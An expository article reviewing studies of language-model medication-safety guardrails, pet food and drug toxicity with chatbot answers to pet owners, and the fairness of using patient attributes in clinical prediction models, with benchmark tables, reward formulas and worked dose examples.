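Context Unrolling is meant to reduce these false alarms by training the models for another round to write out a check before flagging anything. The model first states what the doctor is prescribing and for whom. It then recalls the relevant facts about the drug and dose and works out how they interact with this patient's details. For each category, it has to write down the evidence before it sets the flag. False alarms fell in 9 of the 12 models, and unsafe recall stayed above 95% in all of them.

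Control tests with Qwen3-4B suggest that a model has to write the check itself. Another round of training on the original traces left false alarms at 26.3%, and supplying the check in the prompt left them at 24.9%. False alarms fell to 17.1% when the model wrote the check. Khosravi and colleagues acknowledge that the new output format may explain part of the improvement.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For this they went back to the models trained on reasoning traces, so no model received both the written check and the reward. A fixed rule scored eight answers to each case. Leaving out some small bonuses and penalties, the score was

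R = 0.5 × V + g × C − 1.0 × M − 0.3 × F

V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. C is the credit for naming the right risks, and g reduces that credit to a quarter if the verdict is wrong. M is 1 if the model missed a hazard, and F is the number of needless flags.

For the kidney patient, the only decisive risk is kidney impairment, so C is 1.5 for the kidney flag plus up to 0.5 for getting the other categories right. A perfect answer scores 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5. An answer that adds two needless flags scores 1.4, because it loses the credit for the other categories and another 0.3 per flag. An answer that judges the ibuprofen safe scores −0.875. For the healthy adult, a correct answer scores 2.0 and one with a single needless flag scores −0.3.

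Missing the hazard therefore lowers the score by about 3.4 points, and a false alarm lowers it by 2.3. A missed hazard counts about one and a half times as much as a false alarm, compared with 100 times as much in the milder kitchen example. Khosravi and colleagues set these weights by hand.

The table gives unsafe recall and the false alarm rate for four of the models. The last two columns are alternatives that both start from the reasoning traces.

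| Model | Untrained | Reasoning traces | Traces, then written check | Traces, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% / 10.0% | 98.4% / 24.6% | 97.1% / 17.1% | 95.5% / 12.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% / 15.0% | 96.6% / 13.4% | 96.0% / 7.2% | 97.6% / 12.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.5% / 28.0% | 96.3% / 16.9% | 96.6% / 10.9% | 98.4% / 28.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 89.1% / 56.4% | 95.3% / 15.4% | 96.6% / 16.9% | 98.4% / 40.1% |

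The reward mostly helped with hazards that take several steps to recognise, such as a penicillin allergy that makes a related antibiotic risky (if the allergy record is right, which it often isn't). It also caused many more false alarms on some models, including the two guardrails in the table.

Qwen3-14B with the written check had the highest accuracy, 94.5%. It missed about 15 of the 379 unsafe prescriptions and raised about 25 false alarms. With the reward instead of the check, it missed 9 and raised 42 false alarms, which is better if a missed hazard is at least three times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed hazard is 100 times as bad, flagging all 729 prescriptions would beat both, but a pharmacist would then have to check every prescription, just as they would without a guardrail.

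### What the profile adds

To measure how much the patient profile helped, Khosravi and colleagues trained second versions of six of the models using only the diagnosis, symptoms, drug, dose and duration. The models with the profile were 12.0 to 20.0 percentage points more accurate than the versions without it, mainly because their false alarm rates were 12.1 to 39.7 points lower. The versions without the profile also caught most unsafe prescriptions, but they flagged a large share of the safe ones too.

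Without the profile, the twins also had trouble identifying the danger. None of them correctly identified any risk from tobacco or caffeine, and they did much worse on allergies. They still recognised most risks in pregnancy, presumably because the diagnosis often revealed the pregnancy.

The gap of 12 to 20 points probably overstates how much the profile helps. The twins were trained on explanations that mention facts missing from their input, which may have taught them to guess at illnesses. Khosravi and colleagues concede that training the twins on explanations suited to their input could narrow the gap.

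### Blank and swapped profiles

A model may be given a patient's profile without using it. To test for this, the group took finished models and changed only the profile in the test prompt, either leaving it blank or replacing it with another patient's. The table shows unsafe recall and the false alarm rate for Qwen3-4B.

| Profile in the prompt | Untrained | Trained on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
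| The patient's own | 75.2% / 10.0% | 98.4% / 24.6% |
| Blank | 81.3% / 18.9% | 99.7% / 57.4% |
| Another patient's | 69.8% / 47.1% | 95.0% / 64.0% |

Blanking the profile changed accuracy by less than 2 points in each of the four untrained models tested. Khosravi and colleagues conclude that untrained models make little use of the profile. That seems too strong, because the prompt also contains a short description of the case, which apparently stayed in place when they blanked the profile. In their sample record, the description is of a 72-year-old man on warfarin who also takes aspirin every day, so a model can spot the danger without the profile.

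Removing every mention of the patient lowered unsafe recall in the untrained models by 10 to 25 points. Swapping in another patient's profile also changed their verdicts, so these models do use patient information, though often badly.

When the patient's profile was blank, the trained version of Qwen3-4B raised far more false alarms but still caught nearly every hazard. Some of the increase may be due to unfamiliarity, since the model was trained on complete profiles. But its false alarms rose even further when it was given another patient's profile, where every field could be filled, so it was responding to the profile's contents.

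Swapping in another patient's profile shows that a wrong profile affects the verdict, but it doesn't show how much harm that does, because Khosravi and colleagues scored the answers against the original patient's labels. Suppose the original patient has failing kidneys and the other has healthy ones. A model that reads the second profile and clears the ibuprofen is right about that patient, but the test counts its answer as a missed hazard.

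If a hospital had mixed up two records, the original labels would be correct, because the original patient would take the tablets. Even then, the case description would give the model clues that a real mix-up might not, and missing a deadly allergy would count the same as missing a minor caution. Patients also usually forget one medicine or deny one illness rather than misreport a whole profile. A test of false reports would have to falsify one field at a time, keep the patient's true label, and count the additional hazards the model missed.

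### Changing one fact at a time

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) change single facts about a patient and update the correct answer to match, so the test shows whether a model's verdict moves in the right direction. Their 467 multiple-choice questions come from published prescribing rules, such as the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that may be unsuitable for older adults. Of these, 284 describe a fixed patient and 183 test the effect of a change in age, kidney function, illness or a similar fact. Experts reviewed every question.

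One rule is to reduce the dose of tramadol, a strong painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) is below 30 ml a minute. The patient in the question is 73 and has a clearance of 52, so his kidney function doesn't require a lower dose of any of the listed painkillers. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted his clearance and correctly identified "none of the above" as the answer, but then argued that tramadol can build up in patients with impaired kidneys and chose it.

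This kind of mistake was common. All 28 models did worse on the changed patients than on the fixed ones, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 45.1%. Models gave the right answer 57.7% of the time when the new fact called for a warning, but only 37.1% of the time when it meant that a warning no longer applied. Of the wrong answers in the second case, 85.6% mentioned the changed fact but still gave the warning.

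The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, because when a warning no longer applies, the correct option is often "none of the above", which models tend to avoid. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 60% when that option became the right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in Hou and colleagues' test, did not show this weakness. It correctly answered 74.6% of questions that called for a new warning and 77.9% of those where the warning no longer applied. But it answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of the linked pairs, compared with 20.0% for the average model.

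Accuracy also depended on the type of fact. Models were right 84.5% of the time when the change concerned pregnancy, but only 30.0% when a rule depended on whether the patient had a particular illness. Many pregnancy rules are simple and well known, while other rules have thresholds and exceptions.

Medical training helped only partly. On the changed patients, MedGemma-27B scored 51.4%, compared with 33.3% for the general model of the same family and size, but it got 76.1% of the new warnings right and only 32.4% of the withdrawals. Hou and colleagues suggest having models tie each warning to the condition that triggers it, then recheck that condition before answering. The written check in MedGuardBench is similar, and it reduced false alarms, the corresponding error, in most models. Neither group reports running the trained guardrails on these pairs.

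A model that keeps warning about a drug even when the patient's profile indicates it is safe is a nuisance if the profile is accurate, but can protect the patient if it isn't. If a patient wrongly reports that his kidneys are healthy, this model still warns him about ibuprofen, while a model that always follows the profile approves it. Training a model to rely on the profile therefore makes errors in the profile more dangerous.

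### Real patients

Khosravi and colleagues also tested their models on real patients, using US reports of side effects, a national health survey and a hospital database, and labeled the prescriptions using fixed clinical rules. Qwen3-14B with the written check wrongly flagged 91 to 98% of safe prescriptions for real patients, compared with 7.2% for invented ones. Before any of this training, it flagged 58 to 67% of safe prescriptions for real patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe prescriptions flagged and the share of safe ones cleared, so a model that flags everything scores 50%. Qwen3-14B scored 62 to 67% without the training and 51 to 53% with it.

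The other trained models did little better, with false alarm rates between 71 and 98%. Many fields in the real profiles were empty, and blank profiles had already made trained models more likely to flag prescriptions. Khosravi and colleagues also suspect that the simpler invented profiles taught the models to treat any medical detail as a sign of risk. They regard the false alarm rates as upper limits because the rules behind the labels are crude.

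Training made most models much better at naming the right hazard. Qwen3-14B with the written check named it for 79 to 91% of the unsafe patients, up from 11 to 20%. Part of this gain came from naming several hazards at once. Only 27 to 41% of the categories that the trained models flagged for unsafe patients matched a hazard in the labels. The share of correct flags may be higher, since the labels listed only the decisive hazards.

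False alarms would also be more of a burden in a pharmacy, where far fewer than half of prescriptions are unsafe. If 50 in 1,000 were unsafe (an invented figure), Qwen3-14B would catch 48 and raise about 68 false alarms at its test rates. With a false alarm rate of 91%, it would raise about 865, and pharmacists would soon stop reading them.

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,547 prescribing decisions from hospital records. It includes wrong options that only the patient's details rule out, such as a penicillin-type antibiotic for someone with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy. The best model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of drugs only 46.1% of the time. Some of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues examined came from models overlooking facts stated in the record.

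Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with no special training for the task, on the records of 277 NHS patients. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their medicines and only 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got everything right, including the remedy, for only 46.9% of the 277. The false alarm rate is probably understated, because the one clinician who judged the answers saw the model's output first. When Normand and colleagues ran the model again on patients it had cleared, it cleared them again only 62.9% of the time.

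Of the 178 classified failures, 86% came from misapplying medical knowledge to the patient or to how the NHS works, and 14% were factual errors. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and documented frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, although treatment at that stage often aims at comfort. In another, a patient was taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg and one 1.25 mg tablet. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, but no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg dose.

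A clinician estimated that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and another 43.5% only mild harm. In the worst case, which could have caused severe harm, the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately without recognising that the patient was taking it to control their heart rate.

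## Food and medicine for dogs and cats

Toxicologists who use animal tests to set food limits for people usually allow a factor of 10 for differences between species. A pet owner has the opposite problem, because he knows that a food or medicine is safe for people and wants to know whether it is safe for his animal. He can't rely on a single factor, because the difference between species is small for some substances and very large for others.

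*Household Food Items Toxic to Dogs and Cats* (Cortinovis and Caloni, 2016) reviews foods that people can safely eat but that can poison pets, including chocolate, onions, grapes, macadamia nuts and the sweetener xylitol. A chatbot that assumes the food is for a person would call all of them safe.

### Why the same substance harms one species and not another

Manufacturers use xylitol in sugar-free gum, sweets, baked goods and dental products. It has little effect on insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, in people, but in dogs it triggers a strong release of insulin and blood sugar drops sharply. According to Cortinovis and Caloni, this has happened at doses as low as 0.03 g per kilogram of body weight, or 0.15 g for a 5 kg dog. Liver failure has followed doses of 0.5 g per kilogram or more, and the mechanism was still unclear when they wrote.

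These thresholds mark where harm becomes possible. Cortinovis and Caloni cite a study of 192 dogs seen at American teaching hospitals after eating xylitol. The median dose was about ten times the lowest known to cause low blood sugar, yet only 30 of the dogs developed it, and all 192 survived. In other reports of dogs whose livers did fail, a chihuahua recovered from 45 g per kilogram and a poodle died after 2 g or less.

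Paracetamol, a painkiller that most people tolerate well, can kill a cat. The human liver attaches glucuronic acid to much of a dose, which allows the body to excrete it. Cats lack a working form of the main enzyme for this step, so more of the drug turns into toxic by-products. These damage the cat's red blood cells until they can no longer carry enough oxygen.

Permethrin, an insecticide in many flea treatments for dogs, kills insects by making their nerve cells fire repeatedly. Dogs break it down fast enough to tolerate a concentrated dose on the skin. Cats break it down much more slowly, probably because their glucuronidation is weak. A dog's flea treatment can therefore cause tremors and seizures in a cat.

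The word "pet" in a question is not specific enough to judge whether a food is safe. Onions harm both dogs and cats, but based on the doses in Cortinovis and Caloni's review, 20 g can cause significant changes in the blood of a 4 kg cat, while a dog of that weight would have to eat 60 to 120 g. Macadamia poisoning had been reported only in dogs at the time of the review, but this doesn't show that the nuts are safe for cats, which are much fussier eaters and may rarely eat them.

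Chocolate is dangerous to dogs mainly because of theobromine, a stimulant related to caffeine. Washington State University's *Chocolate toxicity in dogs* (2026) explains that dogs break it down slowly, so it stimulates the heart and nervous system for longer. The veterinary site dvm360 gives theobromine a half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, of 17.5 hours in dogs and 6 to 10 hours in humans.

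### One bar of chocolate and three eaters

The dose depends on the amount eaten, the type of chocolate and the eater's weight:

dose in mg/kg = theobromine per gram × grams eaten ÷ body weight in kg

The FDA's *Leave Chocolate Out of Rover's Celebrations* lists milk chocolate at 57 mg of theobromine per ounce and dark chocolate with 70 to 85% cacao at 227 mg. A 100 g bar therefore contains about 200 mg if it is milk chocolate and about 800 mg if it is dark.

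*Chocolate Toxicosis in Animals* (Hayes, Merck Veterinary Manual) puts mild signs in dogs, such as vomiting and diarrhoea, at 20 mg/kg, effects on the heart at 40 to 50 mg/kg, and seizures at 60 mg/kg and above. *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 49, Revision 1 (FGE.49Rev1)* (Silano, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the few human trials for EFSA. In one trial, 84 volunteers took single doses of theobromine. Doses of 250 mg had no harmful effects, while 1,000 mg caused some headaches and nausea. In another, 42 volunteers drank 979 mg every morning for three weeks. Most tolerated it, though it had a laxative effect on ten and two dropped out.

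| Eater | 100 g of milk chocolate | 100 g of dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg dog | 40 mg/kg: effects on the heart possible | 160 mg/kg: seizures likely, death possible |
| 30 kg dog | 7 mg/kg: no signs expected | 27 mg/kg: vomiting or diarrhoea |
| 70 kg adult | 3 mg/kg: no ill effects expected | 11 mg/kg: perhaps a headache or nausea |

The milk chocolate is dangerous for the small dog and probably harmless for the large one, so the verdict depends on the dog's weight as well as its species. It also depends on the type of chocolate, because the large dog, at 30 kg, can eat the milk bar but may be sick after the dark one.

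Much of the difference between the small dog and the human comes from body weight. A 70 kg mastiff that ate the dark bar would also get 11 mg/kg, which is below the dose at which Hayes expects even mild signs. Species matters more for how long the exposure lasts. After absorbing 160 mg/kg, the 5 kg dog needs three half-lives, or about 52 hours, to bring the amount down to 20 mg/kg. A human would need 18 to 30 hours for the same eightfold reduction.

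The estimate for the large dog and the dark bar is less certain than it looks in the table. Hayes estimates that unsweetened chocolate contains 15.5 mg of theobromine and caffeine combined per gram, and multiplies this by the cocoa percentage on the label. By that method, a 100 g bar with 75% cocoa would contain about 1,160 mg of the two stimulants, and the 30 kg dog would get 39 mg/kg, just short of the level that affects the heart. Two reputable references thus lead to different advice about the same dog. Some dogs also have a gene variant that leaves them with less of an enzyme that breaks down these stimulants, according to Cortinovis and Caloni, and an owner is unlikely to know whether his dog has it.

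For grapes and raisins, even the dose is a poor guide to the danger. Cortinovis and Caloni cite one set of reports in which some dogs showed no signs of poisoning after eating as much as a kilogram of raisins, while others died after a handful. They therefore recommend treating any amount as a possible emergency. The judgment about raisins depends heavily on the species, but a dog's weight adds almost nothing, so it makes sense to use the same default judgment for all dogs.

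### How well models answer pet owners

Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *PETQA*, collected 10,076 text questions about dogs and cats, and another 8,751 with pictures, from a Korean question-and-answer site where verified veterinarians had replied. They then tested 18 models on 2,000 of the text questions. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, broke each answer into single facts and compared them with the facts in the veterinarian's answer. The factuality score combines two shares:

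F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's facts that the veterinarian's answer supports, and R is the share of the veterinarian's facts that the model's answer covers. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 0.569, with an average P of 0.535 and R of 0.678.

A true statement lowers P if the veterinarian didn't make it, and the models wrote a good deal that the veterinarians hadn't, so the score doesn't mean that 43% of what GPT-4.1 told owners was false. A veterinary expert also judged only 85 of 100 sampled reference answers correct. The judge model's factuality scores correlated modestly with human scores, at about 0.41.

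The score is even less informative about poisoning, because it counts every fact equally. Suppose a veterinarian makes five points about a cat that has eaten onion soup, and a model repeats four of them but leaves out that onions are poisonous. The answer would still get a P of 1, an R of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, far above the best model's average.

Kim and colleagues sorted the questions into diagnosis, treatment, basic knowledge and miscellaneous, so their results don't show toxicity separately. They also had a model filter out uninformative answers, such as generic advice to visit a clinic. That filter makes sense for a test of knowledge, but when a dog has just swallowed something dangerous, telling the owner to go to the vet immediately may be the most important advice.

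Giving the models passages from a veterinary reference book improved factuality in 12 of the 18 models, but raised the best score only to 0.571. Fine-tuning on the veterinarians' answers lowered factuality in 11 of 14 models, whose answers became shorter and vaguer as they grew closer to the veterinarians' style. The strongest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and Kim and colleagues turned off extra reasoning where a model offered it, so newer models may do considerably better.

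Griot and Ward (2026), in *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions*, measured readers' perceptions of answers to two questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-4o and one experienced veterinarian answered each question in 150 to 250 words. The 201 people who rated the answers, about half of them veterinarians or veterinary students, didn't know who had written which. About 68% preferred ChatGPT's answers, and 88% trusted them, while 80% trusted the veterinarian's.

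The largest gap was in empathy, where ChatGPT averaged 4.53 out of 5 and the veterinarian 3.35. The quality averages were closer, at 4.28 and 4.03, and members of the public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers higher than people with veterinary training did. Griot and Ward did not check whether the answers were correct, and two questions would be too few to draw conclusions about toxicity. Their result is still relevant to safety, because owners may have less reason to doubt a warm, well-organised answer. Kim and colleagues' scores show a similar gap between how helpful answers seemed and how factual they were. A judge model gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.92 out of 5 for helpfulness, while Gemini's factuality score was 0.55.

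Neither study changes only the species in a question, so neither measures how much the species affects accuracy. Hou and colleagues' method for human patients would work for this too. A tester could ask whether a flea product containing permethrin is safe for a 5 kg dog, and then for a 5 kg cat. The test would also need pairs of questions with the same correct answer for both species, such as whether a large amount of onion is safe, to detect models that become more cautious whenever a cat is mentioned.

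### When the owner has to guess

Every report about a pet comes from someone else. Parents also report for small children, but most children eventually learn to correct them, which a dog can't do. More than 90% of animal poisonings are accidental and occur at or near the owner's home, according to *Some food toxic for pets* (Kovalkovičová, Šutiaková and colleagues, 2009), but the owner often doesn't see what happened. Someone who comes home to a torn wrapper knows roughly what is missing, but may not know when it was eaten or which of two dogs ate it.

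Figures from the poison hotline run by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) show what owners have to identify. Callers in 2025 reported exposures to more than 376,000 substances, according to the ASPCA's *Top 10 Pet Toxins of 2025*. Over-the-counter products, including painkillers, supplements and skin creams, made up 16.9%, food and drink 16.4%, chocolate 13.6%, veterinary products 9.1% and insecticides 3.8%. Many of the exposed animals may never have become ill, and the figures don't record how often callers got the details wrong.

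Small mistakes in an owner's report multiply. Suppose an owner says that his 6 kg dog ate half a bar of milk chocolate. That is about 17 mg/kg, below the threshold for mild signs, and a system that relies on his report would tell him not to worry. If the dog actually weighs 5 kg and ate a whole bar of dark chocolate, the dose was 160 mg/kg, more than nine times as high. The wrong weight makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1.2, the wrong amount by a factor of 2, and the wrong type of chocolate by a factor of 4. A system that can ask only one follow-up question should therefore ask for the label.

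For medicines, the product can matter even more. Many of the veterinary products in the ASPCA figures were flavoured chews, which are easy to give but tempt an animal to eat everything in the container. If a dog does this, the owner can truthfully say that the product is made for dogs, but the dose could still be dangerous. An owner who mentions only "the usual flea drops" may have bought them for the dog and put them on the cat.

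Waiting to see whether the animal falls ill is a poor way to check the owner's report. Hayes advises veterinarians to consider making a dog vomit if it ate the chocolate recently, for example within two hours, and still seems normal. Signs usually appear after 6 to 12 hours according to Hayes, or 2 to 4 hours according to Cortinovis and Caloni. By the time the dog's behaviour contradicts that report, the best time for treatment has usually passed.

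A safer method is to calculate the dose from the worst case that fits what the owner knows, using the largest amount that could be missing and the lowest plausible weight. If two dogs were in the room, the system should assume that each ate the whole missing amount. The worst case is not always an emergency. If the label shows that the bar was milk chocolate and the dog weighs at least 25 kg, even a whole 100 g bar gives at most 8 mg/kg. If nobody can find the label, the worst case is 32 mg/kg, and calling the vet is worthwhile even if it turns out to be a false alarm.

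Owners also report their own interpretation of symptoms, and a model may repeat it. One owner in Kim and colleagues' collection thought that his dog was in heat and posted a picture of her discharge. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, also attributed the discharge to her heat cycle. The veterinarian had answered that it was probably pyometra, an infection of the womb that can be fatal if untreated. The model did mention pyometra as a possibility when it was given passages from the reference book.

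### What owners give away

Owners give up almost no privacy by telling a chatbot their pet's species, weight and age. Health privacy laws generally protect people rather than animals, and an employer or insurer can do little with the fact that somebody owns a cat. Abbasian and colleagues' food agent had to ask people about their illnesses, but a system for pets can ask for species and weight without prying. Owners also have little reason to lie about either, so false reports will mostly be mistakes.

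What the animal ate is often sensitive information. Human prescription medicines were the third most common category in the ASPCA figures, with heart medicines, antidepressants and ADHD drugs at the top. An owner who reports that the dog swallowed antidepressants reveals that someone in the household takes them. Recreational drugs made up another 1.9% of exposures, and ASPCA's *The Top 10 Toxins of 2025* (2026) lists marijuana and psychedelic mushrooms among them. An owner who fears trouble with the police may say that the dog "ate something in the park", which protects the owner but puts the dog at risk.

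## Clinical models: who gains from disclosing an attribute

The prescription guardrails were more accurate on average when they had a patient's profile, but some patients may still have been better off disclosing nothing. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, looked for such cases in clinical prediction models. Many of these models are formulas with a few dozen inputs that predict, for example, whether a patient will die in intensive care. They are much simpler than chatbots, so researchers can easily train one version with an attribute and one without.

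One of their models screens for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The table gives its error rates on the patients used to train it.

| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
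| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex removed about 10 errors overall but added about 5 among the young men and older women, so these patients got worse predictions after disclosing the same facts as everyone else.

### Fair use of a group attribute

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions that a model should meet before it uses such attributes. Let h₀ be the model trained without them, and let h(g) be the model trained with them when it is told that the patient belongs to group g. R(g, model) is the model's error rate among people who really belong to g. Fair use requires, for every group g and every other group g′:

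R(g, h(g)) ≤ R(g, h₀)

R(g, h(g)) ≤ R(g, h(g′))

The first condition, rationality, requires that each group do at least as well as it would under the model without the attributes. The second, envy-freeness, requires that no group would get better predictions by claiming to be another group. If both hold, patients who want accurate predictions have no reason to lie about their attributes or withhold them, unless they mind disclosing them more than they value the gain.

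However, some people don't want an accurate prediction. A patient waiting for a transplant may prefer a model that overestimates his risk of organ failure, and neither condition gives him a reason to be honest.

### How an extra fact makes a prediction worse

The paper illustrates the problem with 101 patients and a model that has only their age and sex as inputs. Suppose all 25 young men and all 25 older women have an illness, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. Without age and sex, a model does best by classifying everyone as healthy, which gives 50 errors.

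Now add age and sex in the usual way, as separate terms in a sum. A young man scores t, being female adds f, being older adds o, and the model predicts illness when the total is above zero. To classify everyone correctly, it would need:

- t > 0 for young men and t + f + o > 0 for older women
- t + f < 0 for young women and t + o < 0 for older men

Adding the first pair gives 2t + f + o > 0, and adding the second gives 2t + f + o < 0, so no choice of numbers works. The model has to misclassify at least one group, and it makes the fewest errors by misclassifying the smallest, the 24 young women. It classifies them as ill and everyone else correctly.

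Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but errors among young women rise from 0 to 24. This violates both conditions, because a young woman would get the right answer if she withheld her age and sex or claimed to be an older man. The result doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt on average, because the theorem assumes that the system can choose the best verdict for each group separately, which this sum doesn't allow.

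An extra term for being both young and female would fix the example. But the number of combinations grows quickly with more attributes, and each one needs enough patients to estimate its term. A developer can also train a separate model for each group, but a small group's model is then based on very little data.

Choosing between finished models by their total error can also leave people with no benefit from reporting their group. In another of the paper's examples, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests, and groups A and B each start with 20 errors. One test removes 15 of group B's errors and none of group A's. The other removes 10 of group A's and none of group B's. A developer who minimises total error picks the first test, so group A still has 20 errors.

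### Six clinical datasets and a kidney model

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models on six clinical datasets, training on 80% of the patients and evaluating on the other 20%. The standard method, a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute, produced a statistically significant violation of fair use for at least one group in four of the six datasets. The count was five when they measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, or how reliable the stated risks were.

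Some of these violations may be due to chance. The tests used a 10% significance level. At that level, six independent tests would produce at least one false violation 47% of the time, even if no group lost anything. The paper recommends correcting for the number of tests.

Among the evaluation patients, adding the attributes by the standard method lowered the overall error rate in only one of the six datasets. Using a separate model for each group lowered it in five, by as much as 7 percentage points. But in four datasets, separate models raised the error rate of the worst-affected group by more than 7 points, and in one of them by 23.3 points.

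The same paper audits a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white. The text and the table give different ranges for the gains across groups, though both show these two groups losing. Men in the second group would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race.

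Including sex and race in the model lowered the error rate for Black women by 3.5 points, to 55.5%, which is still worse than a coin toss. Training a separate model on Black women gave a much larger improvement of about 33 points. A developer who checked only whether each group gained would have approved the first model for Black women.

### Letting patients see what a fact is worth

One remedy is to ask for an attribute only when it helps. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which patients choose what to report after seeing the expected gain in accuracy. The systems are meant to ensure that each attribute a patient reports improves the expected accuracy of their prediction, and that patients who report nothing get predictions at least as good as those of a model trained without the attributes.

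The second guarantee rules out the common shortcut of letting patients leave a field blank and having software guess the answer. On one set of intensive-care data, a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by 4.6 points, so patients who kept their attributes private would get worse predictions.

To build such a system, Joren and colleagues first train a pool of models that use different combinations of attributes. They assign the best model in the pool to each combination a patient might report. Then they test each request for an attribute on other patients and delete the request if the attribute doesn't reliably improve predictions. In the sequential version, patients report one attribute at a time and see the expected gain before each choice.

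The order of disclosure matters, for example, in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model can use age and HIV status. HIV status is a *sensitive attribute*, one that can harm its owner if disclosed or that the law specially protects. After a patient reports having HIV, the system estimates that also reporting an age of 30 or over will reduce errors by 21.5%. For patients with HIV who are under 30, it estimates that reporting age will not reduce errors, so it removes that option.

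A simple menu of options can mislead the same patients. It shows a gain of 3.7% for reporting HIV alone and 16.7% for reporting HIV and an age of 30 or over. The 3.7% is an average over all ages, so it may not apply to a patient aged 30 or over, who would naturally subtract it from 16.7% and conclude that reporting her age adds 13%.

The table compares the standard model, which requires every attribute, with the sequential system. The third column gives the change in accuracy for the worst-affected group, in percentage points, relative to a model without the attributes.

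| Task | Error rate: standard → sequential | Worst-affected group: standard → sequential | Share of attributes requested by the sequential system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 29.1% → 24.3% | −1.1 → −0.4 | 58.3% |
| Heart patients, eICU data | 21.4% → 10.2% | −1.3 → +3.1 | 83.3% |
| Heart patients, MIMIC data | 19.4% → 15.7% | −0.9 → −1.6 | 91.7% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% → 36.1% | −0.4 → +0.2 | 75.0% |
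| Lung cancer | 19.6% → 18.9% | −0.4 → +0.3 | 58.3% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 20.4% → 11.1% | 0.0 → +4.3 | 75.0% |

The sequential system was more accurate in all six tasks and required less information from patients. On the MIMIC data, however, predictions for one group were still less accurate when its members reported that information, so the guarantees didn't fully hold for new patients.

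Most of the improvement in accuracy came from having several models to choose from. Joren and colleagues also built a minimal system, which offers only the standard model and the one without attributes. Its error rate was within 0.2 points of the standard model's in every task, though it requested at most three quarters of the attributes. For lung cancer it requested none, so those patients had been giving the standard model their age and sex for almost no gain in accuracy.

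Joren and colleagues simulated patients' choices and left tests with real users to future work. They assumed that patients would understand the stated gain and weigh it sensibly against their reluctance to disclose, which frightened patients may not do. A developer who later retrains the system on data from patients who opted in will also learn little about those who opted out.

### Gains too small to prove

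The expected gain shown to a patient is an estimate, and for a small group it can be a poor one. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculated how many patients a hospital would need to show that an attribute benefits every group. For yes/no predictions and groups of equal size, each group needs at least

m = ln[1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)²] / ln(1 + ε²)

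patients. Here k is the number of yes/no attributes, ε is the smallest gain worth having, and v is the highest acceptable probability of error, averaging the risk of claiming a gain that doesn't exist and the risk of missing one that does. Tossing a coin gives an error probability of 50%.

With two attributes, a gain of 1 percentage point and an error probability of 25%, the formula requires about 16,000 patients in each of the four groups. For a gain of 5 points, it requires about 645 per group. The kidney audit had roughly 410 evaluation patients across all six groups combined. These are minimum numbers for the hardest cases, so a hospital with fewer patients might still detect a large effect, but it couldn't count on it.

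Cornelis and colleagues applied this to 13,337 hospital patients, predicting whether each would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Adding age and race lowered the overall error rate by 0.26 percentage points. For the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45, it raised the error rate by 2.16 points, or about 15 more wrong predictions. With these data, any test of whether every group gained at least 0.2 points would have an error probability of at least 40%. They conclude that the hospital would probably keep the model that omits age and race.

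Predictions of length of stay were easier to evaluate because the size of each error gives more information than whether a prediction was right or wrong. All four groups seemed to gain, and there was enough data to test this, but the threshold for a worthwhile gain was only about 0.06 days per patient.

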